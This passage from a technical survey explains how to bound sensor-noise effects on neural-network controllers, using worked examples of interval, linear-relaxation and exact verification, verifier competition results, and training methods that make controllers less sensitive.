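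Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, avoid the sum over time steps by recording the largest error in each run and applying the conformal rule to those maxima. The runs then have to be exchangeable, but the errors within a run may depend on each other in any way. With a single bound for the whole run, the rule needs only 19 runs to give a finite bound at 95 percent coverage. Frames from the same run cannot be counted as independent samples, so 10,000 frames from 19 runs count as 19 samples.

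### Bias, drift, dropouts and heavy tails

A constant bias is easy to miss if the reference comes from the sensor itself. In *NeuronsGym*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) measured the noise of a LiDAR, a laser distance scanner, on a small wheeled robot. They recorded 50 frames at each of five places and used each place's average as the true distance. The errors lay between −0.05 and 0.05, presumably in metres. This method measures the scatter of the readings reasonably well, but a scanner that always read 10 centimetres too far would give the same result, because the average would contain the same offset. Detecting a bias requires an independent reference, such as a tape measure.

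An engineer who knows the bias can subtract it to get a smaller bound. If errors range from 0.02 to 0.04, a symmetric bound has to be 0.04, but subtracting 0.03 from each error reduces it to 0.01. A bias that varies between machines is harder to handle, because even a million readings from one drone contain only one example of how a sensor was mounted. Those readings give no coverage guarantee for the next drone off the production line. Such a guarantee would require measurements from many drones.

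Li and colleagues also found that an offset in the robot's estimated position was harder to train with than random noise. In their hardest layouts, a controller trained with neither reached 68 percent of its goals. Training with noise raised this to 87 percent, while training with an offset lowered it to 65 percent. Each figure is an average of only 20 trials, so the three-point drop means little, but the 22-point gap between training with noise and training with an offset is large.

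Drift makes the bound depend on the length of the recording. A gyroscope measures the rate of rotation, and a controller that adds up its readings to get an angle also adds up their errors. A constant error of 0.01 degrees per second becomes 0.6 degrees after a minute and 36 degrees after an hour, so a quantile from one-minute recordings is far too small for an hour-long mission. The bound should grow with the time since the last correction, as in Lin and colleagues' model of a rover whose position error grows by 0.1 metres a second in the dark.

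Dropouts, where the sensor gets no reading, need a separate model. A laser scanner may receive no reflection from a dark surface or at an awkward angle, and the software must then substitute a value for the distance. If it substitutes zero, the error is the entire distance to the wall. In a 5-by-8-metre arena like the one Li and colleagues used, a bound wide enough for such errors would allow almost any reading. They modelled the number of abnormal points in each frame separately from the ordinary noise and checked the model against 1,000 real frames. For a certificate, it is sensible to detect a missing reading before it reaches the controller and prove a separate property for the substitute value.

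The choice of coverage matters much more when sensor errors have heavy tails. If errors follow a bell curve, raising coverage from 99 to 99.99 percent makes the bound about 1.5 times as large. If the chance of an error larger than x falls only as 1/x², the same increase makes it 10 times as large. Conformal prediction remains valid for such errors, but it cannot give a finite bound if the sample is too small for the chosen coverage. Dean and colleagues warn that the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, typically fails to estimate a maximum consistently. They add that a related measure of tail risk would need billions of samples to guarantee 99.999 percent reliability.

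### Perception errors that depend on the state

Control textbooks often assume that sensor noise doesn't depend on the machine's state. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) notes that the errors of learned perception can depend on the state and be "wildly biased". A noise bound can then have high coverage even though the sensor fails badly in one place. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020) gives an extreme example with an unstable plant whose state is a single number. The perception is perfect except around one point. Random test states would almost never land there, so the measured coverage could be practically 100 percent. But if the controller has to steer the plant through that point, the error there can push the state out of the region where the perception was tested.

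Dean and colleagues give a bound that varies with the state. They assume that the perception error changes at a limited rate S as the plant moves away from a state in the training data. If the error at the training states is at most R₀, then at a distance r from the nearest one:

- perception error ≤ R₀ + S r

This is only half of the problem, because the error itself pushes the plant away from the training data. Let d be the largest distance from the data that would occur with perfect perception, and G the largest deviation that the loop produces per unit of perception error. Then r is at most d + G times the error. Putting this into the first inequality and solving for the error gives:

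- perception error ≤ (R₀ + S d) / (1 − S G), provided S G < 1

With R₀ = 0.05 metres, S = 0.1 and d = 0.5 metres, the bound is 0.17 metres if G is 4 and 0.5 metres if G is 8. If G reaches 10, there is no bound, because each increase in error may carry the plant far enough from the data to cause another increase of the same size. The limit on S must also hold over the whole distance the plant may travel, which is about 1.2 metres when G is 4.

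Dean and colleagues tested this with simulated images, including 800-by-600-pixel views from a car's dashboard. The perception error grew with distance from the training data in the way they had assumed. Controllers that ignored this drove the car away from the data until perception failed, while those designed to keep G small kept it close to the data. The weak point is S, which also has to come from measurements. To estimate it, they take the steepest change observed among dense samples around the training states and add a margin, but the margin depends on an assumption about how smooth the error is. The number of samples needed also rises steeply with the number of state variables.

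A cruder method is to divide the states into regions and give each region its own ε. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes the trade-off in choosing the number of regions. More regions let the bounds fit the errors more closely, but each region gets a smaller share of the total failure rate α.

Geng and colleagues tested such regions on Mountain Car, a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, with its position estimated from blurred images. They used 500 runs to choose the regions, 1,500 to compute the bounds and 2,000 to test them. They then computed the range of positions the car might occupy at each of 90 steps and added up the widths. With seven regions the total was 4.36, against 5.51 for the best of the alternatives, which let the bound vary with time instead. With only two regions it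 was above 9, worse than the alternative. The seven bounds held throughout 95.2 percent of the test runs, close to the target of 95. Computing with seven regions took 256 hours, about five times as long as the alternative. On a simulated racing car, the best totals of the two methods were almost equal.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction at run time. For each image from a taxiing aircraft, the method produces a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, and restricts the aircraft's actions based on that set.

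### Too small or too large

If the noise bound ε is too small, real errors exceed it and the controller may be unsafe, but if it is too large, the controller has to be so cautious that it may perform badly. Akella and colleagues describe this dilemma for model errors, and it also applies to sensor errors. A large ε can also make a certificate's proof fail, because errors within the bound may change the network's output by more than δ or push the machine into an unsafe state. Lin and colleagues note that the measurement-robust barrier function, a common kind of safety proof, may not exist when the error bound is large.

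If the proof fails, the engineer can improve the sensor or change the controller. Shrinking ε until the proof succeeds is not a fix, because it lowers the coverage without making the sensor less noisy. Lin and colleagues found values for the two gains in the steering formula that kept the aircraft safe at a coverage of 0.997, where the original values did not. Simply raising the gains did not work. With a high gain on position, the aircraft overcorrected when its position estimate was wrong, and with a high gain on heading, it could drift off course while its estimates showed it aligned with the centreline.

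It is often easier to start by finding the largest ε for which the proof succeeds, then count how many sensor errors exceed it in data that played no part in choosing it. Suppose 16 out of 5,000 independent errors do. The measured coverage is then 0.9968, but at 95 percent confidence the true coverage could be as low as 0.995. Over 200 independent steps, this lower coverage would reduce the chance of staying within the bound from 53 percent to about 38 percent.

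## Computing how far a network's output can move

For a controller that multiplies its readings by fixed gains, the largest shift in the action is ε times the sum of the absolute gains. A neural network has no fixed gains, so finding its largest shift takes an algorithm. The available algorithms trade speed against *tightness*, which is how close the computed bound comes to the true largest shift. Those described here are *sound*, meaning their bounds may be too large but are never too small.

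They are easiest to compare on a network that one can work through by hand. This one has two readings, y₁ and y₂, and two hidden units:

- h₁ = ReLU(y₁ − y₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(y₁ + y₂ − 1)
- u = h₁ − h₂

At the reading (1, 0.5), both hidden units equal 0.5 and the action u is 0. Suppose each component of the reading may be off by up to ε = 0.3, so that y₁ lies between 0.7 and 1.3 and y₂ between 0.2 and 0.8. Because u is 0 at the centre of this box, any bound on the size of u over the box is a valid δ. The true maximum size of u is 0.6, which occurs, for example, at (1, 0.2), where h₁ is 0.8 and h₂ is 0.2.

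| Method | δ it proves | Computation | Activation functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 1.20 | One norm per layer | Any with a limited slope |
| Intervals | 1.10 | About twice the cost of running the network | Any with a computable range |
| Linear relaxation (CROWN) | 0.65 | Roughly one gradient computation per bound | Any that two straight lines can enclose |
| Linear relaxation, box cut in two | 0.60 | Twice as much | The same |
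| Exact solving | 0.60 | Up to one linear problem per on/off combination | Piecewise linear, such as ReLU |

### Multiplying the norms of the layers

The *norm* of a layer is the largest factor by which its weights can enlarge a change in its input. If we measure changes by their largest component, the norm is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. In the example, the first layer has rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), and the output layer has the single row (1, −1), so both norms are 2. A ReLU never enlarges a change, because its slope is 0 or 1. The network therefore enlarges a change by at most a factor of 2 × 2 = 4, and δ is 4 × 0.3 = 1.20.

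To reach that value, one error would have to raise the input of h₁ by 0.6 and lower the input of h₂ by 0.6. The first change requires y₁ to rise by 0.3, and the second requires it to fall by 0.3. Multiplying the norms ignores this conflict, so the product is twice the network's true Lipschitz constant, which is 2.

In a deep network, such losses multiply. If each additional layer makes the bound twice as loose, ten more layers make it 1,024 times looser. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) warn in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that bounds of this kind can be very loose. Their advantages are that they need only the weights, take almost no time to compute, and hold for every reading and every noise bound at once.

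*Semidefinite* methods find a smaller Lipschitz bound by considering all the layers together. Let Δ stand for the difference between two readings, z for a hidden unit's input and h for its output. Since the slope of a ReLU between any two points lies between 0 and 1, every unit satisfies Δh(Δz − Δh) ≥ 0. The solver chooses a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 for each unit and looks for the smallest L such that, for all Δy and Δh:

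- Δu² + 2 Σᵢ λᵢ Δhᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δhᵢ) ≤ L²‖Δy‖²

For changes that the network can produce, the sum is never negative, so |Δu| is at most L‖Δy‖, measured in Euclidean length. The inequality amounts to a condition on a single matrix, which standard solvers can handle.

In the example, setting both weights to 2 gives L = 2, the true constant for Euclidean length. The product of the Euclidean norms is also √2 × √2 = 2, so the more elaborate method gives no tighter bound here, though it can give a much tighter one on deeper networks. The bound is looser for the box, because the ball around the box also contains errors that the noise bound excludes. An error of 0.3 in both readings has a Euclidean length of about 0.42, which gives δ of about 0.85. The matrix grows with the number of hidden units, and Everett places semidefinite methods among those that give tighter bounds but take longer to compute.

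### Passing intervals forward

Interval propagation computes the range of each quantity in turn, starting from the readings:

1. y₁ − y₂ lies between 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1 and 1.3 − 0.2 = 1.1.
2. y₁ + y₂ − 1 lies between −0.1 and 1.1 as well.
3. After the ReLU, h₁ and h₂ both lie between 0 and 1.1.
4. u = h₁ − h₂ lies between −1.1 and 1.1.

The first three steps are exact. The bound is loose only because the fourth step combines the highest h₁ with the lowest h₂, even though no single reading produces both. The unit h₁ reaches 1.1 only at (1.3, 0.2), where h₂ is 0.5, so u is 0.6.

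The result is slightly better than the product of norms because the intervals account for where the box lies. Each unit's input can fall by 0.6, from 0.5 to −0.1, but its output can fall only to 0. With ε = 0.25, neither unit's input would drop below zero, so both methods would give 1.00, twice the true value of 0.50.

In a deeper network, interval propagation treats the ranges entering each layer as independent, so the unnecessary width tends to grow from layer to layer. Everett describes it as the conservative but fast extreme of such methods. It is also easy to program, because an increasing activation function such as ReLU, tanh or the sigmoid only needs to be applied to both ends of the interval.

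### Enclosing each unit between two lines

Linear relaxation keeps track of how the hidden units depend on the same readings. It replaces the bend in each ReLU by two straight lines, one above the function and one below. If the unit's input z lies between a and b, with a negative and b positive, then

- ReLU(z) ≤ b(z − a)/(b − a)
- ReLU(z) ≥ αz, for any α between 0 and 1

If the range does not cross zero, the ReLU is already a straight line there and needs no approximation.

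Zhang and colleagues built CROWN on this idea. To find an upper bound on the output, the algorithm works backwards from the last layer, replacing each hidden unit with its upper line if the unit's coefficient is positive and its lower line if the coefficient is negative. When the algorithm reaches the sensor readings, the bound is a linear function of them.

In the example, a = −0.1 and b = 1.1, so the upper line has slope 1.1/1.2, or about 0.917. The action u contains +h₁ and −h₂, so h₁ gets its upper line and h₂ its lower line. With α = 1:

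- h₁ ≤ 0.917(y₁ − y₂ + 0.1)
- h₂ ≥ y₁ + y₂ − 1
- u ≤ 1.092 − 0.083y₁ − 1.917y₂

At the centre of the box, the last expression is 0.05. Noise can add at most 0.3 × (0.083 + 1.917) = 0.60, calculated in the same way as for a controller with fixed gains. The upper bound on u is therefore 0.65, and by symmetry the lower bound is −0.65.

The coefficient of y₁ shows why the method gives a tighter bound than intervals do. Raising y₁ raises both hidden units, and nearly all of that effect cancels in the difference h₁ − h₂. The remaining 0.05 comes from the gap between the upper line and the ReLU itself. When no unit's input changes sign within the box, as with ε = 0.25, there is no gap and the bound is exact.

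The bound depends heavily on α. With α = 0, it would be 1.10, no better than intervals, and with α = 0.917 it would be 0.642. An extension called α-CROWN searches for good slopes by following the gradient of the bound. An older method, Fast-Lin, always gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one, which is the best choice here. Zhang and colleagues found that, on other networks, choosing slopes separately for each unit raised the noise bound they could certify by up to 26 percent.

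A related technique passes *zonotopes* through the network. A zonotope is a set described by a centre and a sum of shared noise terms, each between −1 and 1, so that terms common to two units can cancel. The standard version also gives 0.642 in the example.

Linear relaxation needs a range for each hidden unit before it can draw the lines. In the example, intervals give the exact ranges because there is only one hidden layer. For deeper layers, the algorithm can run the same backward substitution from each hidden unit, as if that unit were the output. This takes more passes but avoids the wide ranges that intervals would give. In 2018, CROWN took about a minute on one processor core to certify a noise bound for a network of more than 10,000 neurons.

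The method also works for smooth activation functions. Where tanh or the sigmoid bends in only one direction, a tangent bounds it on one side and a chord, the line through two points on the curve, bounds it on the other. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for control engineers, lists the operations that the α,β-CROWN software supports, including ReLU, tanh, the sigmoid, softmax, multiplication, division, sines and cosines. An engineer can therefore bound a formula that contains both the network and the plant's equations of motion, which is useful for analysing the feedback loop.

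### Going through the cases exactly

The network is linear for any fixed choice of which units are on (have positive inputs) and which are off. Two units have four such combinations, and for each one we can find the largest and smallest u by linear programming.

| State of the units | Readings in the box | Range of u |
|---|---|---|
| Both on | Most of the box | −0.6 to 0.6 |
| Only h₁ on | A corner near (0.7, 0.2) | 0.4 to 0.6 |
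| Only h₂ on | A corner near (0.7, 0.8) | −0.6 to −0.4 |
| Both off | None | No values |

The last combination would require y₁ to be below 0.5, outside the box. The exact range is therefore ±0.60.

A *mixed-integer* solver organises this search with a variable s that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. For the ranges in the example, the constraints are:

- h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z
- h ≤ 1.1s and h ≤ z + 0.1(1 − s)

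Setting s to 1 forces h = z, and setting it to 0 forces h = 0. The solver first lets s take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear problem with a slightly loose bound of 0.642. It then fixes s to 0 or 1 for one unit at a time until the bound is exact. The constants 1.1 and 0.1 come from the range of z, so tighter ranges for the hidden units shorten the search.

*SMT* solvers combine logical reasoning with arithmetic. Reluplex, the SMT solver used on the collision-avoidance networks, starts with the linear equations and temporarily allows h to differ from ReLU(z). It repairs these violations one at a time and splits a unit into its two cases only if the repairs keep failing.

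Exact solvers compute the largest possible shift in the output and return the reading that causes it. But they can be slow. Reluplex took four hours to complete a proof for a single ACAS Xu reading. Mixed-integer solvers also need piecewise-linear activations, so they cannot handle tanh exactly.

### Cutting the box into pieces

A loose bound often becomes tight on a smaller box, because fewer units change state there and the two lines lie closer together. *Branch and bound* therefore computes a bound for the whole box and, if the bound is too loose, cuts the box in two and does the same for each half. The final δ is the largest bound among the pieces.

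For the example, suppose we cut the range of y₂ at 0.5. In the lower half, y₁ − y₂ is at least 0.2, so h₁ is always on and equals y₁ − y₂ exactly. With the same lower line for h₂ as before, the bound becomes

- u ≤ (y₁ − y₂) − (y₁ + y₂ − 1) = 1 − 2y₂ ≤ 0.6

In the upper half, linear relaxation gives u ≤ 0.07. The upper bound for the whole box is therefore 0.60 and, by symmetry, the lower bound is −0.60, so a single split is enough to make both bounds exact.

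Which reading is cut can matter a great deal. Cutting y₁ instead of y₂ would have given 0.63. Li and colleagues describe a rule that multiplies each reading's coefficient in the linear bound by the width of its range and cuts the reading with the largest product. Here the products are 1.917 × 0.6 = 1.15 for y₂ and 0.083 × 0.6 = 0.05 for y₁, so y₂ is cut, which is the better choice. Li and colleagues generally prefer this rule to cutting the longest side, though it does not always help.

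With intervals, by contrast, cutting y₂ in half leaves the bound at 1.10, because y₁ can still vary over its entire range within each half, and the conflict comes from y₁. Cutting y₁ in half lowers the bound to 0.90. Intervals need 12 strips to reach 0.65, the bound that linear relaxation gives without any cuts.

Everett describes an algorithm that avoids unnecessary cuts when finding the range of a network's outputs. It first runs the network on random readings to find some of the possible outputs. If the computed range for a piece of the input set already lies within the range of these sampled outputs, cutting that piece further cannot narrow the final answer.

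Cutting up the range of each reading works well when there are few readings. Halving every range once gives 32 pieces for 5 readings, but 2¹²⁵⁴⁴ for the 12,544 pixels of the Lego-road car's camera. For networks with that many inputs, it is better to split hidden units into on and off cases, as an exact solver does. Each split removes the approximation for that unit, and a ReLU network has finitely many on/off combinations, so the search eventually ends. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to a method for including these on/off conditions in the fast backward computation as constraints with adjustable multipliers.

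α,β-CROWN combines all of this on graphics processors. According to Li and colleagues, it can bound tens of thousands of pieces of a box at the same time, and each backward pass costs about as much as computing a gradient. Exact solvers are much harder to run in parallel in this way. For small networks, α,β-CROWN can also call a mixed-integer solver, to which it supplies its own tight ranges for the hidden units.

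### Why the worst case is hard

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample in a given box is *NP-complete*. This means a proposed counterexample is easy to check, but a fast method for finding one in every case would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

One of those problems is *3-SAT*, which asks whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables makes every clause in a set true. Each clause joins three terms with "or", such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". A network can encode this problem by using 1 for true and 0 for false. The hidden unit ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂) then equals 1 if the example clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network has one such unit per clause, and its first output is 1 minus their sum. This output reaches 1 exactly when every clause is true.

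The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, so the network needs a second output to rule out those values. This output is the sum of x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables, where each term is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The formula then has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A fast and exact verifier for all ReLU networks could therefore be used to solve 3-SAT quickly.

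A standard argument that verification takes exponential time in the worst case relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that every algorithm for 3-SAT has a worst-case running time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow (2026) discusses in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, so that argument no longer holds. But verification remains NP-complete, and P versus NP is still open. A faster 3-SAT algorithm also does not automatically make verification equally fast, because translating a network into clauses can produce a far larger problem.

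Worst-case results are a poor guide to how long the computation will take for a particular network. The networks that encode 3-SAT are constructed to be hard, while a trained controller may have only a few units that change state as the input varies within the box.

### What current verifiers can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports the best recent comparison of verification tools. The organisers ran 13 tools on cloud computers of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN came first, finding a proof or a counterexample for 3,164 problems (94 percent). Vibecheck came second with 92 percent. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

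Checking the ACAS Xu networks has become much faster since Reluplex, whose checks took between seconds and days, with some never finishing. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Much of this improvement came from cutting the box into smaller pieces. A deliberately simple baseline in the competition, which searches for counterexamples and then applies linear relaxation without cutting the box, proved only 54 of the 139 properties that hold and found counterexamples to 38 of the 47 that do not.

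Another set of 60 problems comes from an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The network under test includes a second network that generates the camera image, so its four inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that describe the surroundings. The combined network has about 203,000 parameters. Nine tools settled all 60 problems, and the simple baseline settled 15. Replacing thousands of free pixels with four numbers makes the problem much easier, but the proof then covers only images that the generator can produce.

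A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, has 138 million. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 of its problems, but these range from changing a single pixel to changing the whole image. On two vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters, it settled only 123 of 200 problems within the limit of 100 seconds per problem. Transformers contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU.

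The activation function can determine whether a network can be verified. One set of traffic-sign classifiers rounds internal values to plus or minus 1, which makes the output jump. The tools found counterexamples in 36 of the 45 problems but proved no properties. Networks trained to resist noise can also be slow to verify. For six such image classifiers, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 problems, even with 1,000 seconds per problem.

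Many learned controllers are small. The Crazyflie drone controller has 128 hidden neurons, fewer than half as many as an ACAS Xu network, so a local proof for it should usually be feasible if the box of inputs is not too large. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) consider networks of more than a few million neurons still a challenge to verify. For those networks, certificates from random sampling may be the only practical option.

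Global properties, which compare two copies of the same network, have also become easier to express in verification tools. A new version of the competition's file format, released in 2026, added support for properties that involve several networks. In one set of 50 ACAS Xu problems that required the new format, α,β-CROWN settled all of them and the next best tool settled 40.

### Verified, falsified and unknown

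Li and colleagues describe three stages by which α,β-CROWN usually arrives at an answer:

1. It searches for a counterexample. Starting from many points in the box, it repeatedly changes the readings in the direction that brings the output closest to violating the property, and moves any point that leaves the box back inside.
2. If this fails, it computes a bound for the whole box by linear relaxation.
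3. If the bound is too loose, it starts branch and bound, and keeps searching for counterexamples in the smaller pieces until it succeeds or reaches the time limit.

Suppose we want to verify that noise cannot move the action in the two-unit example by more than 0.62. The search finds no counterexample, since the true maximum is 0.60. Linear relaxation gives an upper bound of 0.65, which is too high to prove the property. After one cut, the bound falls to 0.60 and the answer is "verified". If time had run out before the cut, the answer would have been "unknown", even though the property holds. If the limit δ were 0.5 instead, the search could find the reading (1, 0.2), where u is 0.6, and the answer would be "falsified".

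"Verified" means that no reading in the box violates the property. The result applies only to the stated network, box and tolerance. It also normally assumes exact arithmetic, and Manino and colleagues point out that rounding errors in real software can invalidate such proofs.

A "falsified" result comes with a sensor reading that anyone can feed into the network to check it. This counterexample rules out a certificate for this ε and δ, but it does not show that the machine would fail. It may need two sensors to be wrong by the full amount in opposite directions, which might never happen if they share a power supply and drift together. An engineer who can show that such readings never occur may exclude them from the box and run the proof again.

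An answer of "unknown" is not evidence for or against the property. The engineer can allow more time, try another tool or accept a larger δ. Asking the tool for a bound is often more useful than asking for a yes or no. In the example, a tool that cannot prove a bound of 0.62 can still prove one of 0.65, and the machine may tolerate that.

The competition's result files use "unsat" for verified and "sat" for falsified, which is easy to misread. The files describe what a counterexample would look like, so "unsat" means no input fits the description.

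Verifiers can contain errors. In the main track, Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one wrong answer or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools. α,β-CROWN had one, nnenum had 58, NeuralSAT had 94 and Agate had 955. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, so developers had a strong incentive to avoid wrong answers.

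False proofs are harder to detect than false counterexamples. The organisers checked each reported counterexample by running the network on it. If two tools disagreed, a valid counterexample showed which was right, but a wrong "verified" could go unnoticed if no other tool found a counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT returned "verified" for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN did so for 123. ACT may have been better at these problems, or some of its proofs may have been wrong. The designers had already removed most of the problems that had counterexamples, and they warn that the set may therefore fail to expose unsound tools.

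Ladner and colleagues describe a long-term goal of having verifiers produce proofs that a separate program can check. Without such a proof, relying on a single tool's "verified" result for a safety-critical controller would be unwise. Running a second verifier that uses a different method takes little effort in comparison, and disagreements between the two would reveal many of the errors that the competition found.

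## Making a controller less sensitive, and what that costs

A verifier only measures how sensitive a finished controller is. If the smallest δ it can prove is larger than the machine can tolerate, the engineer has to change the controller. The main options are to penalise changes in the action during training, train on whole sets of readings, design the network so that its slope is limited, or choose the action with the best worst-case value at run time.

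Each option must be balanced against performance, because a controller that always gives the same output is perfectly insensitive. *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues, 2022) measures robustness by how much expected reward a controller loses when noise is added, and proves that constant controllers never lose any. Its method therefore first requires the noise-free reward to be within a set tolerance of the best achievable, then looks for the most robust controller that meets this requirement. Most other methods optimize a weighted sum of reward and robustness, which is simpler but sets no limit in advance on how much reward training may give up.

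A controller can also have a large δ and lose no reward. If two actions are equally good everywhere, noise that makes the controller switch between them doesn't reduce the reward, even though the action changes a lot.

### Penalising changes in the action

The simplest method adds a term to the training loss:

- total loss = usual loss + λ × average difference between π(s) and π(s′)

Here s′ is a state close to s, and the weight λ sets how much smoothness matters.

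Smoothing requires choosing how close s′ should be to s. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, point out that smoothing over the whole state space can remove sharp reactions that a task needs. Their method compares s only with states about as far away as the machine moves in one time step. An earlier version had little effect, partly because it averaged over all states and kept smoothing where the controller was already smooth. The new version gives more weight to states where the action changes most.

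The smoothing method was tested on three simulated tasks with two learning algorithms, with noise of standard deviation 0.01 added to the observations. It made the actions smoother in all six cases and raised the reward in five. On a fourth task, which rewards a simulated four-legged "ant" for speed, stronger smoothing lowered the reward. On a real four-legged robot, the smoothed controller followed speed commands about as accurately as the ordinary one, with lower joint speeds and torques. With the sideways speed doubled and no pauses between commands, the robot fell over under the ordinary controller but not under the smoothed one.

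*Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (He and Nakamura, 2026) describes penalties on the slope itself. For a network with several inputs and outputs, the slope at a point is the *Jacobian*, the matrix of partial derivatives. Its norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a small input change. One version of the penalty is zero while the norm is below a chosen limit and rises steeply above it. With a limit of 2.0, a simulated walking humanoid used about a third less energy than without the penalty, and its actions were about 15 percent less jittery.

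Their robot also shows why a small δ for the network may not be enough. The network doesn't set the motor torques directly. It sets target angles for the joints, and a conventional controller pulls each joint towards its target like a spring of stiffness K. If an angle sensor is off by n, and both the network and the spring controller use its reading, the torque at a single joint changes by

- K(1 − 0.25J) n

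where J is the network's slope and 0.25 is a scaling factor on its output. A network that ignores the angle has J = 0 and a δ of zero, but the torque still changes by Kn. A certificate for such a robot should therefore cover the network and the spring controller together. He and Nakamura penalise this combined stiffness instead of J alone. In a test on the real robot, they dropped a 2.5-kilogram weight tied to its hand, and the hand settled in 1.2 seconds instead of 2.4.

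These penalties apply only to the states sampled in training, and a controller can exceed the limit if the extra reward outweighs the penalty. The penalties make a small δ more likely, but a verifier still has to prove that δ is small.

### Training on whole sets of readings

Instead of sampling nearby readings, training can use the bounds that verifiers compute. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, do this with zonotopes:

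1. For each state, the algorithm forms the box of all readings within ε.
2. It passes the box through the network and gets a set that contains every action the noise could cause.
3. It sends the centre of this set to the simulated machine and records the reward.
4. It adjusts the weights to increase the estimated future reward of the centre and to shrink the set.

The algorithm measures the size of the set by the logarithm of its width. For the one-number controller from the lane-keeping example, the width is 2kε, so halving the gain k always lowers the penalty by 0.69 times the penalty's weight. The logarithm has no lower limit as k approaches zero, so the reward has to be strong enough to keep the gain above 0.1, where the vehicle is stable.

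Adversarial training, a more common method, searches for individual harmful readings and trains on those. The search can miss some, while the set in step 2 contains the effect of every one. The bounds computed during training don't certify the finished controller, because the weights keep changing and training visits only some states. An engineer still has to run a verifier at the end, but verification is easier. Smaller sets lead to less overestimation at each layer, so the bounds are tighter and the box needs fewer cuts. Wendl and colleagues report that they could verify their controllers for perturbations up to 9 times larger than they could for controllers trained with standard reinforcement learning.

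*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that allows a direct comparison of two controllers, one trained with standard reinforcement learning and the other trained on sets. ARCH-COMP is a friendly competition for tools that verify feedback loops. In this benchmark, a simulated robot has to avoid a square obstacle and reach a goal region after 6 seconds. Both controllers have two hidden layers of 64 units each.

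| Controller | Result from the tool CORA | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Verified, after repeated splitting | 412 seconds |
| Training on sets | Verified | 2.3 seconds |

Training on sets made the proof about 180 times faster. Both controllers met the requirement, so the result doesn't show that the standard one was less safe. The benchmark varies the starting position by up to 0.2 in each direction but includes no sensor noise. The comparison also covers only one pair of networks, and three of the four researchers behind the training method also develop CORA. The speed-up may differ for other controllers, though a difference this large is unlikely to come from random variation in run time.

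### Networks with a built-in limit

The product of the layers' norms is a valid Lipschitz bound for a network, though usually a loose one. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, control this product directly. They rescale each layer's weights so that its norm equals an adjustable number cᵢ, and add a penalty to the imitation loss:

- λ × max(c₁c₂…c_M − L, 0)

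The penalty is zero once the product is at most L, so training doesn't make the network flatter than requested. After training, the product of the cᵢ bounds the ratio of output change to input change for every pair of readings, without a search or a solver. If the product is 5 and each reading is off by at most 0.03, each component of the output changes by at most 0.15.

Wu and colleagues trained controllers on 100 recorded runs of an expert and tested them with random noise and two types of deliberately harmful noise. The table gives the average reward without noise and under the most damaging of the three types.

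| Task | Noise bound | Ordinary cloning: no noise / worst | With Lipschitz limit: no noise / worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.03 | 3,340 / 889 | 3,330 / 1,094 |
| Walker2D | 0.03 | 4,378 / 1,394 | 4,370 / 2,268 |
| Humanoid | 0.03 | 5,399 / 2,348 | 5,313 / 3,548 |
| CartPole | 0.10 | 483 / 186 | 473 / 207 |

The limit reduced the noise-free reward by at most about 2 percent. It helped the simulated humanoid a lot, but the one-legged hopper still lost two thirds of its reward under the worst noise. The limits differed between tasks, from 5 for the humanoid to 50 for the hopper. Wu and colleagues found that a limit that is too high has no effect, while one that is too low reduces noise-free performance.

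They also prove a bound on the reward lost to noise, but it is too loose to be of much use here. For a controller that draws its actions at random, the bound is

- lost reward ≤ R_max/(1 − γ)² × largest change in the action probabilities

R_max is the largest reward in one step, and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. With a common value of γ = 0.99, the first factor is 10,000 R_max, but the total discounted reward cannot exceed 100 R_max, so the bound is informative only if noise changes the action probabilities by less than 0.01. For CartPole, a Lipschitz limit of 10 and noise of 0.1 allow each of the two action scores to move by 1, which can change the probabilities by 0.46. The resulting bound on the lost reward is 46 times the most that any controller could earn, so the bound on the change in the action is much more useful.

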